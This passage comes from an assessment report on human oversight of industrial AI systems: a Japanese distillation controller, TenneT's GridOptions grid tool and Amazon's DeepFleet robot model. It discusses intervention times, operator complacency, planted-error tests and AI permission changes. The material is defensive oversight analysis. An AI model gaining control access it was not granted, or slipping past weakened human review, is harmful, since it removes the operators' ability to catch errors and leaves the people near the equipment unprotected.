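The override rate needs the most care. Operators at the utility rejected four of the AI's 1,000 plans in the first month. If that is their normal rate, they will reject one plan or none in about one month a year by chance. Over three months they should reject about 12, and chance alone would produce three or fewer in only about one in 400 such periods. A real fall could mean that the AI has improved or that operators have stopped checking, so the reassessment should include a test with planted errors to help distinguish the two. A rise could mean that the AI no longer fits the network, perhaps because the utility has built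 new lines.

The three-month limit on time without manual practice is based on evidence from aviation. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots' mental skills had significantly deteriorated after four months without flying. An owner with its own test results should use those instead.

A change in the AI's permissions needs a faster response than a change in people's habits. If the monthly list of accounts shows that the AI can suddenly write to a controller it could previously only read, the owner should remove the access first and investigate afterwards. If review time falls gradually, the owner has time to plan a test.

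The person who reviews these measurements shouldn't be the one whose budget depends on the AI's savings. The reviewer also needs the authority to reverse a change, which at the tank could mean lowering the AI's limit back to 4 metres. If the company decides to keep the higher limit for the extra cheap electricity, it should record that the tank is now under autonomous control on quiet nights and stop counting the operator as a safeguard against overflow.

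## Three systems assessed from start to finish

A chemical plant in Japan, the Dutch grid operator's control room and Amazon's warehouses all use systems whose owners or makers have published enough for a partial assessment. The main gaps concern time, since nobody has published how much time a person has to stop any of these systems. Numbers marked "assumed" are invented for illustration, and an owner would replace them with measurements.

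### The published facts

A reinforcement-learning controller ran part of a distillation column for 35 days in January and February 2022, according to Yokogawa, the control-systems company that built the controller, and JSR, which owns the plant (Yokogawa, 2022). The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves have to be adjusted to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation couldn't do this when rain or snow suddenly changed the temperature, so operators had set the valves by hand.

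The controller learned on a simulator of the plant. Yokogawa's undated case study *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that engineers checked the controller against past and live data, and that operators then typed the valve settings it proposed into the control system themselves. The companies let it move the valves only after these steps. They kept the plant's interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met, and its emergency shutdown system. They also planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned. According to Yokogawa's summary of the 35 days, people only had to monitor.

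ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, formally adopted the controller in March 2023 after almost a year of further use. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control. A larger successor followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated AI agents directly control the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reported early results showing that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

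The Dutch grid operator, TenneT, uses a tool called GridOptions to look for ways to avoid overloads expected the next day. Lines in a substation connect to metal bars called busbars, and switches called couplers join the bars. Opening a coupler splits the substation electrically and shifts power to other routes, which costs far less than paying power stations to change their output.

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covered nine substations. For each hour and each permitted arrangement of couplers, the tool calculates the load on every line, including the load if any one part of the grid failed. It keeps arrangements that stay within limits for a long time, then searches for the best-scoring sequences through the day, with a penalty for each switching action. From these it picks 20 to 30 plans that differ in line loading, amount of switching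 and substations used. The operator chooses among them on a dashboard. Simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%.

TenneT's first deployment used a fixed shortlist of plans instead of computing new ones every evening. New plans took too long to compute, and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar ones each day. The tool recalculates the effects of the listed plans daily. Staff update the list less often, for example once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

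In 2025, Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot and DeepFleet, a model that it says "coordinates our robots' movements" and improves their travel time by 10%. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes four models trained to predict how robots will move. Their intended uses include routing and rescheduling. The most accurate model overall predicted 60 seconds of movement with an average position error of 8.7 metres, after allowing for differences in timing. Its estimate of the share of time that robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4%.

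Amazon uses separate measures to protect people. An Amazon Robotics executive told TechCrunch in 2019 that the company relied on training, physical barriers, procedures and systems on board the robots. Workers who enter the robots' area wear a vest that signals their presence. Amazon says robots slow down or change route to avoid the wearer, and stop if they get too close.

### The results side by side

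The legal rows treat each system as if it ran in the EU and in Montana. The EU row follows the European Commission's draft guidelines.

| | Distillation column | GridOptions | DeepFleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output route | Direct actuation of two valves | Screen message | Probably commands, through fleet software |
| Place relative to the safety system | Outside, but able to affect it (level C) | Outside, but able to affect it (level C) | Outside, but probably able to affect it (level C) |
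| Gathering and analysing | Machine alone | Machine alone, beside the operators' own tools | Machine alone |
| Choosing | Machine unless stopped | Person, from the machine's list | Machine alone |
| Acting | Machine unless stopped | Person | Machine alone |
| Time to intervene | Not published | Hours before switching starts | Not published; probably seconds near a person |
| Evidence of real review | Good before connection, thin since | Operators cross-check their tools; no acceptance or catch rate | None published |
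| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk, but open to dispute | Not high-risk |
| Montana | Risk management policy, if the plant counts as critical | Possibly the same | Probably no duty |
| Category | Supervised automation, if operators can stop it in time | Advice | Autonomous control, if its output sets the routes |

### The distillation column

Yokogawa calls its product "autonomous control AI", meaning an AI that works out the best control method by itself and can handle some situations it hasn't encountered before. That definition doesn't mention people, but whether the column is under autonomous control in the sense used here depends on the operators. Like Google's cooling system, the controller was only advisory at first, and nothing moved until an operator typed in its values.

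Suppose a wrong valve position would do harm 10 minutes after the first alarm. Suppose also that an operator needs 2 minutes to notice, 4 to find the cause and 1 to take over, and that the column needs 2 to respond. The total is 9 minutes, one less than the time available, so this is supervised automation.

During the 35 days, however, operators called a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. Assuming such a call takes 3 minutes, the total rises to 12 minutes and the operator is too late. A standing rule like the one suggested for the water tank would cut the total to 5 minutes. Staff say that the controller works within 5% of the target level, so the rule could be to stop it whenever the level leaves that band.

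The same calls are the best published evidence that operators were paying attention. The operators rang because the AI was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Before connecting the AI, the companies had asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. Since then the operators have become comfortable with it, and staff quoted in the case study put its reliability at 100%. ENEOS could test whether operators still look closely by planting bad valve movements on the simulator Yokogawa built to train the controller.

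The fallback mode is weaker than it first appears, because it requires operators to set these two valves by hand. Staff say they can simply stop the AI and return to the normal control system, but that system could never control these valves automatically. They also say that a person can't operate both valves at once, as the AI does. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the AI had eliminated manual inputs, and in the same announcement an ENEOS manager mentioned the retirement of experienced staff. Unlike the water company, which only has to maintain its old controller, this plant relies on a skill that its operators may no longer practise.

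Yokogawa's accounts also leave a question about change control. The 2023 announcement says the same AI model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, while the case study says a new version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. These may be different shutdowns. In either case, the plant or the model changed, and an assessor would want to see the review that followed.

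In Europe this controller would face few duties under the AI Act, although it moves valves without anyone's approval. Factories aren't on the infrastructure list, and the controller's purpose is to save energy and keep the product within specification. The Fadhili agents are a closer case, since gas supply is on the list, but they too exist to improve efficiency. A court that gave weight to the second half of the Act's definition might disagree, because acid gas can contain poisonous hydrogen sulphide and a malfunction could endanger people whatever the agents are for.

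In Montana, an AI that operates two valves may count as controlling a plant "in part", and the owner would then have to write a risk management policy. At a site with large amounts of butadiene, OSHA's management-of-change rule would probably matter more, since it would cover connecting the controller and arguably each new version of it.

Yokogawa reports a significant decrease in manual intervention at Fadhili, which implies that operators still step in sometimes. When a system has several agents, an assessor should also test what happens when an operator stops one while the others keep running, because each may have learned to rely on what its neighbours do.

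The verdict on the column could change to autonomous control, depending on how quickly a bad valve movement does harm and whether the operator on shift may stop the AI without asking permission. Both facts are missing.

### The Dutch control room

GridOptions' output is advice. No published source describes a connection between GridOptions and a coupler, and a benchmarking study by NESO, the British grid operator, found that tools of this kind weren't integrated with grid operators' control systems. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based on two half-shifts in TenneT's control room, reports that operators always make the final decision and start the switching themselves. Even a routine switching action requires coordination with people on site.

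Operators might still take the tool's advice almost every time, but TenneT hasn't published how often they do. If they adopted one of the tool's plans on 96 of 100 congested days, its category would stay the same, although the tool would largely determine how the grid is arranged.

The fixed shortlist makes a high acceptance rate less worrying than it would be elsewhere. If each of 25 new plans took 5 minutes to understand (assumed), operators would need more than two hours every evening, and they would probably start to skim. With a shortlist, they can study each plan once, without time pressure, and spend the evening deciding whether it suits the next day's conditions. An assessor should therefore look for evidence of judgement both in the sessions where operators evaluate new plans and in the nightly choice.

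Operators reviewing a shortlist can reject a bad plan, but they can't easily notice that a better one is missing. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) uses real data from the Dutch grid to test a method that finds every best trade-off within set limits on switching. The method found plans with little switching and no calculated overloads that a faster, approximate search had missed. The paper doesn't compare it with GridOptions, which also uses approximate methods, so nobody knows how many good plans the GridOptions shortlist lacks. The paper's calculation also covers only overloads, so a plan that passes could still cause voltage problems, which other checks have to catch.

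Once the line loadings were ready, the exact search took under three minutes for a heavily congested day. That speed would make it more practical to produce new plans every evening, but operators would again face unfamiliar plans. Viebahn and colleagues also want to use GridOptions closer to real time. At present, an operator who chooses a plan at ten in the evening for switching at seven the next morning (both times are assumed) has nine hours to reconsider. A version that proposed switching for the next ten minutes would need a new assessment, even if the dashboard looked the same.

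Koster followed one overload step by step, and that account is the best published evidence of how TenneT's operators think. The load on a line rose to 110% of its limit and then 120%, although the forecast had shown no problem. The senior operator tested two switching options in the live control system and found neither sufficient, then isolated part of the grid, temporarily accepting less backup, and arranged for two producers to reduce output. The cause was a facility that was generating 70 megawatts after declaring zero.

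Koster doesn't mention GridOptions when describing this event. The event suggests that operators can still solve a hard problem without the tool, but it offers little evidence of how they treat the tool's advice. Koster describes the tool as at an early stage and says that operators consult it to compare its options with their own judgement. Two half-shifts with eight operators are too little evidence to establish how often they overrule it.

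The same event exposes a weakness in the nightly check. GridOptions and the simulation that verifies its plans use the same power forecasts. If a producer declares zero but generates 70 megawatts, a harmful plan can look sound in both. The operator gets independent evidence only from live measurements the next day, and may then have minutes instead of hours to act. An assessor could put a false declaration in the forecast and see whether anyone questions the resulting plan.

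This version of GridOptions may not even be an AI system under European law. Its developers list artificial intelligence among their keywords, but this first version contains no learned model. It combines load calculations, filters, random sampling and a standard shortest-path method, and its developers mention machine learning only as a way to speed it up later. The AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and lawyers could argue about whether a search designed by engineers does that.

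If the Act does apply, the classification depends on what TenneT says the tool is for. Viebahn and colleagues list its aims as security of supply, cheaper congestion management, easier maintenance and faster responses. These mostly concern running the grid well, and a day-ahead plan is only indirectly linked to line damage, so the tool probably falls outside the high-risk class. However, the Commission's draft classifies a detector that supports decisions on load and stability as high-risk. If TenneT's documents described GridOptions as protecting lines from damage, it could be high-risk too, even though the operator is free to choose. GridOptions could then face heavier duties than the controller that runs the distillation column, although it operates no equipment itself.

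Under Montana law, a tool like GridOptions probably does not "control" the grid even in part, though its recommendation could be a substantial factor in a decision. The exclusion for technology that communicates in natural language may not apply, because the tool presents tables and diagrams. NERC's fifteen-minute test would probably exclude the day-ahead tool, since a bad plan does its damage the next morning, but it could cover a real-time version. Stewart and colleagues describe the American electric sector as having no widespread regulation of AI, so oversight depends mostly on these general rules.

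We don't know which accounts can operate the couplers, and the answer could change the category. If GridOptions or any program that reads its plans has such an account, the plans may no longer be advice. Knowing how often the operator catches bad plans planted as a test wouldn't change the category, but it would show whether TenneT can count the operator as a safeguard.

### The warehouse fleet

Suppose a warehouse floor has 800 robots and each needs a new routing decision every 20 seconds. That makes 40 decisions a second, far too many for a person to approve. If DeepFleet's output determines those routes, the individual movements are under autonomous control.

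A person may still be able to supervise the traffic as a whole. If a jam takes 15 minutes to spread across the floor (assumed), a floor manager who sees it forming can close an aisle or hold back new tasks. But a robot 3 metres from a worker and approaching at 1.5 metres a second (both assumed) reaches the worker in two seconds, too soon for a supervisor at a screen to prevent the collision. The fleet could therefore count as supervised automation for congestion and autonomous control for collisions.

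How DeepFleet's output reaches the robots is less clear than Amazon's announcement suggests. The models in the paper predict movements, and Amazon Robotics wrote that it "eventually" hoped to use what they learn for applications beyond simulation. Logistics Matters' *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets* compares DeepFleet with chatbots. Training on next-word prediction gave chatbots a basis for answering many kinds of question, and Amazon expects location prediction to do the same for managing fleets. The predictions direct robots without anyone's approval if planning software turns them into routes, but they are advice if floor managers only read them as a congestion forecast.

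An average error of 8.7 metres may be acceptable for forecasting a traffic jam, but it is too large for steering around a worker, so protection has to come from barriers, on-board detection and the vest. Forecasting may not be completely separate from protection, though. Before Amazon introduced the vest, workers marked out the area where they would work, and the traffic planner routed robots around it. If DeepFleet now feeds that planner, an assessor should check that the model can't send a robot into a marked area, whatever it predicts.

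Fixed rules can enforce such limits. In the paper's simulator, a robot has to reserve the floor positions it will cross, and it waits if another robot has already reserved one. This kind of rule keeps robots apart, but it protects a worker only if the system also reserves the floor around that person. The paper also mentions a live controller that settles conflicts between robots, without describing how it works.

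Better routing, like the tank's optimiser, can cause the protection to be needed more often. Suppose robots have to stop for a worker four times a day and the detection fails once in 100,000 stops (both assumed). A collision would then happen about once every 68 years. If faster routes pass closer to the places where workers retrieve fallen items, and the number of stops doubles (assumed), a collision would happen about once every 34 years. Amazon could check whether stops have become more frequent by comparing the number per worker entry before and after it introduced DeepFleet.

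Amazon says that the vest uses "AI and sensors" to draw a path around the wearer. If a learned model helps decide when a robot stops for a person, that model is part of a safety function, which puts it at usage level A1. In the EU, it would come under machinery law and the AI requirements due to be added to that law. It could therefore be subject to stricter requirements than DeepFleet, the model that directs the fleet. Almost no requirements would apply to DeepFleet, which would stay outside the high-risk class because warehouses aren't on the infrastructure list and its purpose is efficiency.

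Montana's law would probably add no duties for DeepFleet unless an order warehouse counts as a critical infrastructure facility. The system with the least human control in the table is therefore subject to the fewest AI-specific duties. This is defensible if the barriers and detection work, since a badly routed parcel harms nobody, but it would be hard to defend if Amazon relied on the traffic planner to keep robots away from people.

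Amazon hasn't published a safety rating for the detection, the name of whoever can halt a floor, or the routing method that takes over when DeepFleet is off. The assessor should first request a record of what happens between a DeepFleet prediction and a robot's next move. If the record shows that a person makes the decision between those two steps, the verdict changes to advice.
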